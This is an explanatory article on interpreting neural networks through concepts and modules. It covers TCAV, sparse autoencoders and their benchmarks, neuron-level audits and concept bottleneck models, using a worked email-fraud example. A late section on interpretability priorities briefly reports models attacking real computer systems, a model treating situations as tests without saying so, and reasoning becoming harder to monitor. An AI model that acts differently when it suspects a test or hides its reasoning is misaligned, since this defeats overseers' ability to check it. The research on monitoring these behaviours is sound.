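# Concept embeddings and modular subroutines as explanations of neural models

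## What does it mean to explain a model by concepts or by modules?

Concept-based and modular explanations are two ways to inspect how a neural network makes decisions. A concept-based explanation describes a decision through properties that a person can recognise and name, such as "striped chest" in a photograph of a bird or "time pressure" in an email, and ties each property to a number or vector inside the model. A modular explanation splits the computation into components with named jobs, such as "find" or "count", which run in order like subroutines in a program. Much of the early work on both dealt with images, while more recent work applies them to the large language models behind chatbots.

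### Networks, vectors and scores

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a picture, and passes them through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. Training sets the weights by repeatedly measuring how far the network's outputs on example data are from the right answers and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Ordinary training optimizes only for good predictions, so no step attaches a meaning to any particular number inside the network.

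A hidden state is the vector, or ordered list of numbers, that a network computes at some layer while processing an input. It may contain thousands of numbers, and a person can print them all and still learn nothing from them.

An embedding is a vector that represents something, most often a word. Training gives words that occur in similar contexts vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a weakness of early word embeddings with the word "bank". Each word had a single vector, so the bank that holds money and the bank of a river shared one. Later networks use the surrounding words to compute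 a new vector for each occurrence of a word.

The transformer is the network design behind most current language models. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for inspecting such models, treats this embedding as the token's starting hidden state. Successive layers then revise these vectors through attention, which mixes information from other tokens into each one. A large language model is a very large transformer, usually trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token. It takes the dot product of the last hidden state with a vector for each possible token, which gives each token a raw score called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024)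 describes. A network that sorts emails can end in the same way, but with two possible outputs instead of tens of thousands.

### One email, explained twice

Suppose a model classifies an email as fraudulent. The email claims to come from a bank called Northbank and warns that an account will close tonight unless its owner fills in the attached form. The table shows how each kind of explanation might account for the classification.

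| By concepts (strength × weight) | By modules (step and result) |
|---|---|
| Time pressure: 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8 | Extract the sender: "northbank-help" |
| Asks to open an attachment: 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 | Compare the domain with Northbank's own: no match |
| Routine business tone: 0.2 × −1.0 = −0.2 | Find the request: open the attached form |
| Starting value: −1.3 | Decide: fraudulent |

The figures in the table are invented, but the concepts are close to ones in use. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) trained a model to tell fraudulent from legitimate emails using six concepts, including "time pressure", "attachment interaction" and "reply request". It classified 92.3% of test emails correctly. Their model is a concept bottleneck model, which predicts the concepts first and then computes the verdict from them alone.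 In the left-hand column of the table, the four contributions add up to a logit of 1.5 for "fraudulent", which corresponds to a probability of about 82%.

The right-hand column is a program, a set of modules run in order, where later steps can use the results of earlier ones. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) describes a system of this kind that answers questions about pictures. Given "How many cubes are behind the sphere?", such a system finds the sphere, selects the objects behind it, keeps the cubes and counts them. A different question produces a different program, and a person can read the trace of each run from top to bottom.

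Both explanations are incomplete. The list of concepts shows how the evidence added up, but not how the model got from the text of the email to the 0.9 for time pressure. The program shows the order of the steps, but the module that finds the request may itself be a neural network that is no easier to interpret than the whole model. The opaque parts are now smaller and have names, so the value of the explanation depends on whether those names are accurate. The two approaches also combine easily. In the system that Mao and colleagues built, the step that filters objects takes a concept, such as "red", as its argument.

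### Three meanings of "concept embedding"

The literature uses "concept embedding" for at least three different objects.

In research on trained image networks, a concept embedding is a direction, or vector, in a network's hidden space that an analyst has associated with a concept. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, uses the term this way, as does *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025). A well-known method for finding such a vector, which leaves the network unchanged, comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To apply it to the email filter, an analyst would collect some emails that press for time and some random ones, run both sets through the network, record the hidden states at one layer and fit a flat boundary between the two groups. The vector perpendicular to that boundary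 is the concept activation vector for "time pressure".

In a concept embedding model, by contrast, the vector is part of the network's own computation. In *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022), the network computes two vectors for each concept, *c*⁺ for "present" and *c*⁻ for "absent", along with a probability *p* that the concept is present. It then passes the mixture *p* *c*⁺ + (1 − *p*) *c*⁻ to the next stage. Because the network derives both vectors from the input, two emails with the same *p* for time pressure can still have different vectors for it, whereas a concept activation vector is the same for every email.

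The remaining meaning is closest to a word embedding. Each concept has one learned vector, which is shared across all inputs. Mao and colleagues learn one vector each for "cube", "sphere" and "cylinder". Another part of their system turns each object in a picture into a vector in the same space, and the cosine similarity between that vector and the one for "cube" determines the probability that the object is a cube. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developer Guide Labs put a similar dictionary of concept vectors into a language model, Steerling-8B. Guide Labs likens the entries to token embeddings. In Steerling-8B, a small separate network reads the hidden state and gives each concept a strength, without comparing the hidden state directly with the concept vectors. The model then adds up the concept vectors in proportion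 to those strengths.

Discarding a concept activation vector would not change the network's outputs, but removing the vectors from a concept embedding model, or the dictionary from Steerling-8B, would break the computation.

### Post hoc and by design

Post hoc explanations are fitted to a model after training, while explanations by design are made of parts that the model uses to produce its output. Kim and colleagues chose the post hoc approach partly because people who already have an accurate model may not want to replace it. Their method also lets analysts ask about a concept that nobody had in mind when the network was trained, as long as they have examples of it.

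Post hoc methods are weak because nothing in ordinary training makes a network organize its hidden states around the concepts an analyst will later look for. Madsen and colleagues raise this problem for classifiers that detect concepts in hidden states. Such a classifier may detect "time pressure" with high accuracy, which shows that the hidden states contain that information, but the network may not use it to produce its output.

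In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey of explanations by design, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether the interpretable components lie on the critical path of the computation, so that modifying them directly changes the output. A change in output does not by itself show that a component is on this path, because adding a concept activation vector to the hidden state of an ordinary network can also change its output. Kim and colleagues rely on this effect to measure a network's sensitivity to a concept. But there is no guarantee that the network normally uses this post hoc direction to reach its outputs, whereas a concept bottleneck model must compute its outputs through its concepts.

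Many models fall in between. If the six concepts leave out something useful about emails, a developer can pass an extra, unlabelled vector to the final stage alongside them. Accuracy may improve, but part of each decision now bypasses the named concepts. Gao and colleagues still count such hybrids as explanations by design that give up some fidelity to gain capability. As with concepts, a developer can build a network out of named modules from the start, or a researcher can search a finished network for stretches of computation that behave like subroutines.

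### Causal and semantic faithfulness

Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a description for human readers that consists of a short label, a one-sentence definition and some characteristic words. Either part can be wrong, so an explanation built into a model by design can still mislead. An explanation has causal faithfulness if it correctly predicts the effects of changing the model's variables. It has semantic faithfulness if the labels correctly describe what those variables encode.

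They start from a decomposition of the logit into contributions φ, one for each concept *c*, plus a residual ρ that no concept accounts for:

ℓ = Σ φ(*c*) + ρ

They then set five conditions, of which nativeness, agreement and validity make up causal faithfulness, and interpretation and coverage make up semantic faithfulness.

Nativeness requires the model to use the variables in the explanation to compute its output. The 0.9 for time pressure must be the number that the filter multiplies by 2.0, not another program's estimate from the filter's hidden states.

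Agreement requires the explanation to predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out. According to the table, lowering time pressure from 0.9 to 0 should lower the logit by 1.8. A tester makes the change, runs the rest of the computation and compares the observed change Δℓ with the predicted change Δℓ̂. Agreement holds if |Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ, where ξ is a tolerance stated in advance. When the logit is a plain sum, as it is here, the match is exact. This applies only to edits to the concept variable, because rewriting the email in a calmer tone might shift several concepts at once.

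An intervention is valid only if training has prepared the model for it. If time pressure never rose above 1 in training, setting it to 40 would still produce an output, but that output would reflect how the model happens to extrapolate. Methods that blank out words to see which ones mattered have the same problem, unless the model was trained on inputs with blanks.

Interpretation requires each label to accurately describe what its variable encodes. Coverage requires the named variables to account for at least a stated fraction of the prediction, and the explanation to report the residual. If 0.1 of the filter's logit of 1.5 came from concepts and 1.4 from the residual, the sum would still be correct, but the list of concepts would be nearly useless as an explanation.

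Madsen and colleagues also give a case in which the numbers are right but the label is wrong. A variable labelled "sports" also encodes information about gender. Suppose it adds 1.2 to the logit of some output. Setting it to zero lowers the logit by exactly 1.2, as the explanation predicts, so the causal conditions hold. Yet some unknown part of the 1.2 came from gender, which a reader could not tell from the label. This problem, in which a concept variable carries information that its label does not describe, is called leakage. Switching the variable on and off cannot reveal leakage, because the label has no effect on the measured change, so someone has to examine which inputs raise the variable.

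Meeting the conditions shows less than the phrase "interpretable model" might suggest. The conditions hold only relative to a chosen set of interventions, a tolerance and a coverage threshold, and they are easy to meet if those choices are loose enough. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make every neuron understandable. Guide Labs wrote the conditions together with a model built to satisfy them, and the field has no widely accepted definition or measure of interpretability by design, as Gao and colleagues observe. The list is still useful because a model can meet one condition and fail another, and calling the model "faithful" doesn't specify which ones it meets.

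The same distinctions apply to modules with little change. The causal requirements are that the result of the domain comparison feeds into the verdict and that replacing "no match" with "match" has the effect the program implies. Whether the module really compares domains, or has learned to react to unusually long sender names, is a semantic question.

### What users hope to gain

The simplest hope is that concepts will let users check a model's decision. A user who sees "time pressure 0.9" can reread the email and judge whether anything in it creates time pressure. Bogani and colleagues give the example of a model that misidentifies a bird because it failed to detect a striped chest, which anyone looking at the picture can see. Users can also ask what-if questions by changing a concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe a black bird with a black beak that a model might class as a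 crow when its size is "medium" and as a raven when a user changes the size to "large".

Users also hope to correct a decision. If the 0.9 came from a harmless phrase in a real notice from the bank, the user can set time pressure to 0. The logit then falls from 1.5 to −0.3 and the probability of fraud drops to about 43%, so the model no longer classifies the message as fraud. In a concept embedding model, the user makes the equivalent correction by replacing the mixed vector with the pure "absent" vector.

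Locating the faulty part matters more to developers, because correcting one email doesn't fix the next. Suppose Northbank starts sending mail from a new domain. The trace would show that the sender was extracted correctly, the comparison returned "no match" and the later steps worked as they should, which suggests that the list of domains is outdated. Updating the list would fix every future email of that kind. Schwalbe describes a similar use for concepts in image networks, where an auditor can check whether a network violates common knowledge, such as the rule that eyes usually belong to something that can move.

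These hopes depend on faithfulness in different ways. Correcting the email works only if the filter actually computes its verdict from the number that the user changes, while checking it requires the filter's "time pressure" variable to track roughly what the reader understands by that phrase. If the label is wrong, a user may "correct" a variable that was working properly, and a developer may look for the fault in the wrong module.

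## Can concepts be read out of a network that was trained without them?

The concept activation vector for "time pressure" is a direction in the email filter's hidden space. Kim and colleagues' method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), uses such vectors to measure how consistently a concept pushes a trained network towards a given output. A person must choose the concept to test. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers have applied mainly to language models, search for concepts automatically, with mixed results.

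### TCAV in two dimensions

The steps are easiest to follow in a network whose hidden state at some layer has only two numbers, h₁ and h₂. Suppose three urgent emails produce the states (5, 4), (6, 4) and (5, 5), while three random emails produce (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). A linear classifier separates the two groups with a straight line. The separating line that is as far as possible from both groups is 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ = 3.9. The concept activation vector *v* is perpendicular to this line and points towards the urgent emails. Scaled to length 1, it is (0.8, 0.6).

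The analyst then works out what a small push along *v* would do to the score for a class. Say that the rest of the network computes the logit for "fraudulent" as ℓ = 2h₁ − h₂²/2. The gradient of ℓ, which lists its rates of change in h₁ and h₂, is (2, −h₂). The dot product of the gradient with *v* is the directional derivative:

S = ∇ℓ · *v* = 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × (−h₂) = 1.6 − 0.6h₂

If S is positive, a small step towards "time pressure" raises the fraud logit for that email. The table gives S for four fraudulent emails.

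| Hidden state | Gradient | S |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (2, 0) | 1.6 |
| (5, 1) | (2, −1) | 1.0 |
| (4, 2) | (2, −2) | 0.4 |
| (7, 4) | (2, −4) | −0.8 |

The TCAV score is the share of inputs in the class for which S is positive, here 3 out of 4, or 0.75. It depends only on the sign of S. If the three positive values had all been 0.01, the score would still be 0.75, so a score of 0.75 does not mean that time pressure accounts for 75% of the verdict.

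A classifier can find a line between almost any two small sets of hidden states, so even a random set of emails yields a vector and a score. Kim and colleagues therefore fit the vector repeatedly, typically 500 times, with new random examples each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. A meaningless direction is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, and reversing it turns a score of 0.75 into 0.25, so meaningless directions should average 0.5. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier, "dotted" got a high score for zebras at one layer, but the test rejected those vectors. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" always ranked first. Passing shows only that the effect has a consistent sign, and with 500 runs, even an average of 0.53 could pass.

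### Why a detected concept may not be a used one

A probe is a classifier that detects a concept from hidden states, like the one in the first step of TCAV. Suppose the hidden state had a third number, equal to 1 for emails in French and 0 for all others, while the formula for the fraud logit stayed the same. A probe for "French" would be right every time, but changing the third number would not change the logit, so the directional derivative for "French" would be zero.

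TCAV therefore gives stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it measures how the output would respond if an analyst shifted the hidden state along *v*. But real emails may hardly vary along *v*, in which case the network's sensitivity to it explains few actual classifications. The derivative also describes only tiny shifts, and a larger one could produce a hidden state that no email would.

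Results also depend on which layer the analyst tests, so failing to find a concept in one layer is little evidence about the others. Kim and colleagues' classifiers could detect colours at every layer of an image network, but their accuracy for objects and people rose in the higher layers. The concepts' influence on the network's outputs also varied by layer. Stripes influenced the "zebra" output from early layers on, whereas the influence of a race concept on "ping-pong ball" grew towards the final layer.

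The choice of examples can matter even more. Suppose that h₂ tracks the length of an email and that the urgent emails in the worked example were also long. The vector (0.8, 0.6) then mixes urgency with length. If the analyst had collected urgent emails of ordinary length, the classifier would have returned (1, 0), S would have been 2 for every fraudulent email, and the score would have risen from 0.75 to 1. Both calculations are correct, but only the second vector should be labelled "time pressure". Kim and colleagues saw the same kind of mixing in photographs. When they used a vector built from pictures of chief executives to sort pictures of stripes, the three closest matches were all pinstripes. Sorting in this way is an easy check on what a set of examples has captured.

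One experiment tested TCAV against a known answer, using four networks trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image. The captions were reliable for some networks and partly or wholly random for others. Networks that relied on the captions lost accuracy when they were removed at test time, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. For cabs, every network relied mainly on the picture, while for cucumbers the balance shifted with the reliability of the captions. Fifty people who saw saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

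That is good evidence for TCAV when an analyst knows the candidate concepts and can build clean examples of them. The method also helped with a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The aneurysm concept scored high for grade 1, although doctors associate aneurysms with a higher grade, and the model did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

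### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Nobody can list in advance all the concepts that might matter in a language model. An alternative is to check what makes each of its neurons, the individual units of its layers, fire. Early attempts ran into polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things.

The usual explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each its own direction instead of its own neuron. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it, a hidden state **x** with *n* numbers is a sum over *m* directions **f**, with *m* much larger than *n*:

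**x** = Σ *a*ⱼ **f**ⱼ

Most of the strengths *a*ⱼ are zero for any one input, which makes them easier to recover from **x**. For example, a plane can hold three directions 120 degrees apart. If only one is active, with strength 1, its dot product with **x** is 1 and the other two give −0.5, so setting negative results to zero recovers the correct strengths. If two are active, each with strength 1, their dot products are only 0.5, because each partly cancels the other. The scheme therefore works as long as few concepts occur together. Spaces with thousands of dimensions can hold far more directions that barely interfere with each other.

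A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions from hidden states alone, without labels. It is a small network with two halves. The encoder computes a long list of strengths **z**, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the hidden state:

**z** = *f*(W_enc **x** + **b**_enc)

**x̂** = W_dec **z** + **b**_dec

Here *f* is a function that sets most strengths to zero, and the **b** terms are learned offsets. Each column of W_dec is one learned direction, which the literature calls a feature. Training minimises the average of

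‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**z**‖₁

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term adds up the strengths, so the penalty grows with every feature the SAE uses, and a larger λ gives shorter lists but a worse fit. Some newer designs drop this penalty and cap the number of active features instead. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. These SAEs had 73,728 features, 32 for every dimension of the hidden state, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time.

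What the SAE fails to rebuild is a residual in the sense of the previous section. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, the interpretability researcher Bushnaq (2024) estimated how much this matters for the best SAEs of the time. Replacing the hidden states at one layer with their reconstructions usually made a language model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying how features at different layers interact requires several SAEs at once, which could make the predictions even worse.

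At this point, a feature is only a numbered direction. To name it, Korznikov and colleagues used a common procedure. They collected up to 15 of the passages that activate the feature most strongly and had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write a short description such as "sentiment terms". They then gave a separate copy of the model the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and had it predict which ones did. The feature's interpretability score is the share of correct predictions.

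This procedure checks which inputs activate the feature, but not how the feature affects the output, which a label should also convey. A description based on the strongest examples can also be too narrow. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that might also fire on vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion.

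### AxBench: simple methods against learned features

If SAEs find the concepts a model works with, their features should be good at detecting those concepts and at steering, which means pushing a model's output towards or away from a concept by editing its hidden states. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs on both tasks with methods that need less compute. It took its concepts from the published labels of existing SAE features, 500 for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in the larger Gemma-2-9B. A language model wrote texts containing each concept. The supervised methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

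One of these methods takes the average hidden state of the texts with the concept and subtracts the average of those without it. In the two-dimensional example, this difference in means gives the direction (0.79, 0.62), almost the same as the classifier's (0.8, 0.6). To steer the model, Wu and colleagues added a multiple of the direction to its hidden states while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

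Each detection score in the table is an AUROC value, the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (light retraining) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (learns to detect and steer together) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
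| SAE, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Asking the model to include the concept steered it better than any of the edits to its hidden states. Probes were among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for steering, so a method that detects a concept well may still control it poorly. Similarly, using labelled texts to pick an SAE feature raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

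The detection result deserves some caution, since a method that counts words scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical biases in text written by language models, and it suggests that many of the concepts were easy to detect from vocabulary alone. The steering comparison may also be unfair to SAEs, because it relied on automatic labels that Wu and colleagues consider skewed towards single words. If a label is wrong, the feature scores poorly on a test of the labelled concept, even though it may do something else quite well.

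Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) pursued that objection in *Steering LLMs?*. With a supervised procedure for selecting and labelling features, they got SAEs to steer almost as well as LoRA on AxBench. This partly defends the features as a way to steer models, but gives less support to the claim that they need no supervision. LoRA also scored well below prompting in the original comparison. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also address feature selection. They report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer behaviour, which a label based on inputs cannot do.

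Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025, when it published negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks, meaning practical jobs such as detecting harmful requests. Korznikov and colleagues group these results with AxBench as evidence that SAEs underperform in applications. Later in 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Neel Nanda and other members of the team, described a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress empirically.

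### Would random features do as well?

SAEs may do poorly in applications because they find the wrong directions, or because people use the right directions badly. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial hidden states from 3,200 directions they chose themselves in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of SAE on these states and gave each the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

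When all directions were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variation in the data but found almost none of the directions. One of the three, BatchTopK, came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, which fixes the number of active features for each input, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where a few directions are common and most are rare, all four explained 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the right directions were found, and rare concepts, often the ones an auditor cares about, are the most likely to be missed.

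For real language models, they compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had limited training. One version kept its decoder directions fixed at random values. Another kept its encoder fixed at random values, so chance determined which texts activated each feature. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction change but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

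The soft-frozen SAEs came close to fully trained ones on all the standard measures. In one design, they explained 79% of the variation in Gemma-2-2B's hidden states, against 85% for the fully trained SAE. In another, their interpretability score was 0.88 against 0.90, and language models wrote plausible descriptions of their features, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". They also did well in a test of editing facts, in which the experimenter replaces some feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 at most settings, and soft-frozen ones scored up to 0.78.

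The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on several measures, so it would be too much to conclude that SAE features are no better than random. With random decoder directions, the SAE explained 58% of the variation and scored 0.57 to 0.62 at editing facts. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features reached an interpretability score above 0.7. The soft-frozen version also leaves room for real learning, because a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point. The experiment does undermine the use of these scores as proof that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not as a verdict on SAEs.

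Another check is to train the SAE again from different random starting values (a different seed). If the directions it finds are really there, both runs should find mostly the same ones. Korznikov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Paulo and Belrose, which found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. They also note that the mathematical problem often lacks a unique solution, so several dictionaries of features can fit the same hidden states about equally well. A feature that appears in only one run may still describe a real pattern in the text, but it is hard to defend as a basic unit of the model's computation.

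### Features as a way to discover concepts

Defenders of SAEs reasonably reply that a benchmark starting from a list of known concepts doesn't test the main use of SAEs, which is finding new ones. Someone has to think of "time pressure" before training a probe for it. An SAE trained on the same filter might turn up a concept that nobody had considered, such as references to a court date, and an analyst could then train a probe to detect it reliably. Wu and colleagues accept part of this point. They note that supervised methods require the concepts to be known in advance, and they suggest that the two approaches can complement each other.

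The argument lowers the standard an SAE has to meet, because a source of suggestions can be useful even if many of them are wrong. The suggestions still need checking. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match a meaningful group of texts by chance, and a language model will describe them fluently, as happened with the soft-frozen SAEs. Analysts should therefore treat a discovered feature as a hypothesis and test it by checking whether it activates on new texts that fit its label, changing its strength to see whether the output changes as the label implies, and repeating the search with another seed. Missing features are harder to interpret. If an SAE finds no feature for deception, the model may lack the concept, or the concept may be too rare for the SAE to have learned.

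### Back to single neurons?

In November 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, challenged the premise behind SAEs. He argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons in modern language models already have one main meaning. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's estimates from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B. By these estimates, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

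One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron in an old image network that responds to both cats and cars, and has long been a standard illustration of polysemanticity. After looking at the pictures again, he concluded that it detects a V shape they share. Another neuron, in a language model, fired on words with "pr", on strings of encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text. The addresses also contained "pr" words when decoded. On this view, a neuron often seems polysemantic because the observer has not yet found the right description.

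Some people called the work a historic breakthrough, some interpretability researchers called it merely fine, and thezvi's view is in between. The method is risky because anyone who searches long enough for a common thread may find one, so a description has to predict when the neuron will fire on new text. testingthewaters (2026) reports in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that Goodfire found its automated descriptions predictive of what neurons do. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%, which suggests that few neurons matter for any one input.

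*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested single neurons on practical tasks. At spotting harmful text, neurons beat searches by keyword or by similarity, but classifiers that had learned from labelled examples usually did better still. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Because neurons are part of the model, they add no reconstruction error, unlike a sparse autoencoder, and do not depend on the random seed of a separate training run. If these results hold up, much of the case for learning a separate dictionary weakens.

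### From a complete account to translated activity

Anthropic, which helped make SAEs prominent, has also moved away from the aim they were meant to serve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that its interpretability team long hoped to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives priority to work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Some of its fellows still develop SAEs, including Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), who describe a variant in *Circuits Updates* that averages over turns of a conversation.

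One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they do. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. The team also has to investigate actual misbehaviour, including attacks on real computer systems, and often needs to find out what led a model to act as it did. For this work, an approximate answer now may be more useful than a full description of the network years later.

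Some newer tools translate internal activity into text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe improvements to the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Like TCAV, it uses derivatives, but it averages them over many positions in text to get one linear map per layer. An analyst can then read a hidden state as a list of words without first supplying examples of a concept.

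Natural language autoencoders produce whole descriptions of hidden states. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. One learns to turn a hidden state into text, and the other learns to rebuild the hidden state from that text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt state is close to the original. The method has the same structure as an SAE but uses sentences instead of a list of feature strengths, so it can express combinations and context that separate labels cannot.

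Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent techniques. In a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to the method's descriptions did better than those without. The descriptions became more informative as training went on.

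However, training rewards reconstruction and does not directly require the text to be true or even readable. Korznikov and colleagues exposed the same gap in SAEs. Fluent prose may make it harder to notice, because a false sentence about a hidden state can sound as convincing as a true one. Lindsey argues that it is more urgent to evaluate, improve and deploy methods that inspect a model's internal activity because written reasoning may become harder to monitor.

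## How does a concept bottleneck work, and why give each concept a vector?

A developer who already knows which concepts matter can build a network around them, called a concept bottleneck model, instead of searching for them after training. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this approach for modern neural networks. Older systems of this kind, used to recognise faces and animals, had fallen behind networks that predicted the answer directly from pixels.

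### From input to concepts to output

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The encoder *g* turns an input *x* into a list of concept values **ĉ**, one number for each concept. The predictor *f* turns that list into an output:

ŷ = *f*(**ĉ**) = *f*(*g*(*x*))

The encoder is usually a deep network that stays opaque. The predictor is usually linear, like the weighted sum in the left-hand column of the email table. To convert an ordinary classifier, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to have exactly one unit per concept, and add a term to the training loss that trains each unit to predict its concept's label. People or another model must label the concepts in the training examples, but not in new inputs, because the encoder predicts those.

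The predictor never receives the input, so the design assumes that the input contains nothing useful beyond the concepts. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on these models, writes this assumption as *y* ⊥ *x* | *c*, meaning that the output is independent of the input given the concepts. If two emails have the same concept values, the filter must give them the same verdict, even if their texts are very different.

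The bottleneck also makes interventions simple, because a user can overwrite one concept value and rerun the predictor. Koh and colleagues stress that this changes a value inside the model and does not show what would happen if someone changed the concept in reality. Suppose that swelling often accompanies arthritis of the knee without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve its estimate of how severe the arthritis is, even though making a knee swell would not cause arthritis.

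### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compare three training regimes, which differ mainly in what the predictor learns from.

| Regime | Encoder learns from | Predictor learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Concept labels | True concept labels and outputs |
| Sequential | Concept labels, then stays fixed | The encoder's predicted concepts and outputs |
| Joint | Concept labels and outputs together | The encoder's predicted concepts and outputs |

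Joint training minimises a single loss:

L = L_output(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ L_concepts(*g*(*x*), *c*)

The number λ sets how much concept accuracy matters relative to output accuracy. At λ = 0 the concept labels have no influence, so the result is an ordinary network. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

The choice of regime affects how a model responds to corrections. Suppose the email encoder recognises time pressure poorly, giving 0.6 to emails that have it and 0.4 to emails that don't. A predictor trained on these values may learn a weight of 10, so that the gap of 0.2 moves the logit by 2. If a user then corrects a 0.6 to 0, the logit falls by 6, three times the difference the concept made during training. A predictor trained on true labels of 0 and 1 would learn a weight of about 2. This predictor underweights the encoder's weak signal, but the same correction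 lowers its logit by a sensible 1.2.

### Knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the three regimes on two tasks. In the first, models graded arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, based on ten concepts that radiologists use to assign the grade, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. In the second, they identified the species in 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, based on 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The predictor was linear for the birds but a small three-layer network for the X-rays, so the X-ray models did not have one readable weight per concept.

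The table gives the errors on new images. For the X-rays, these are root mean square errors, measured in grades for the output and in standard deviations for the concepts. The standard network was not trained to predict concepts, so its concept errors come from linear probes fitted after training.

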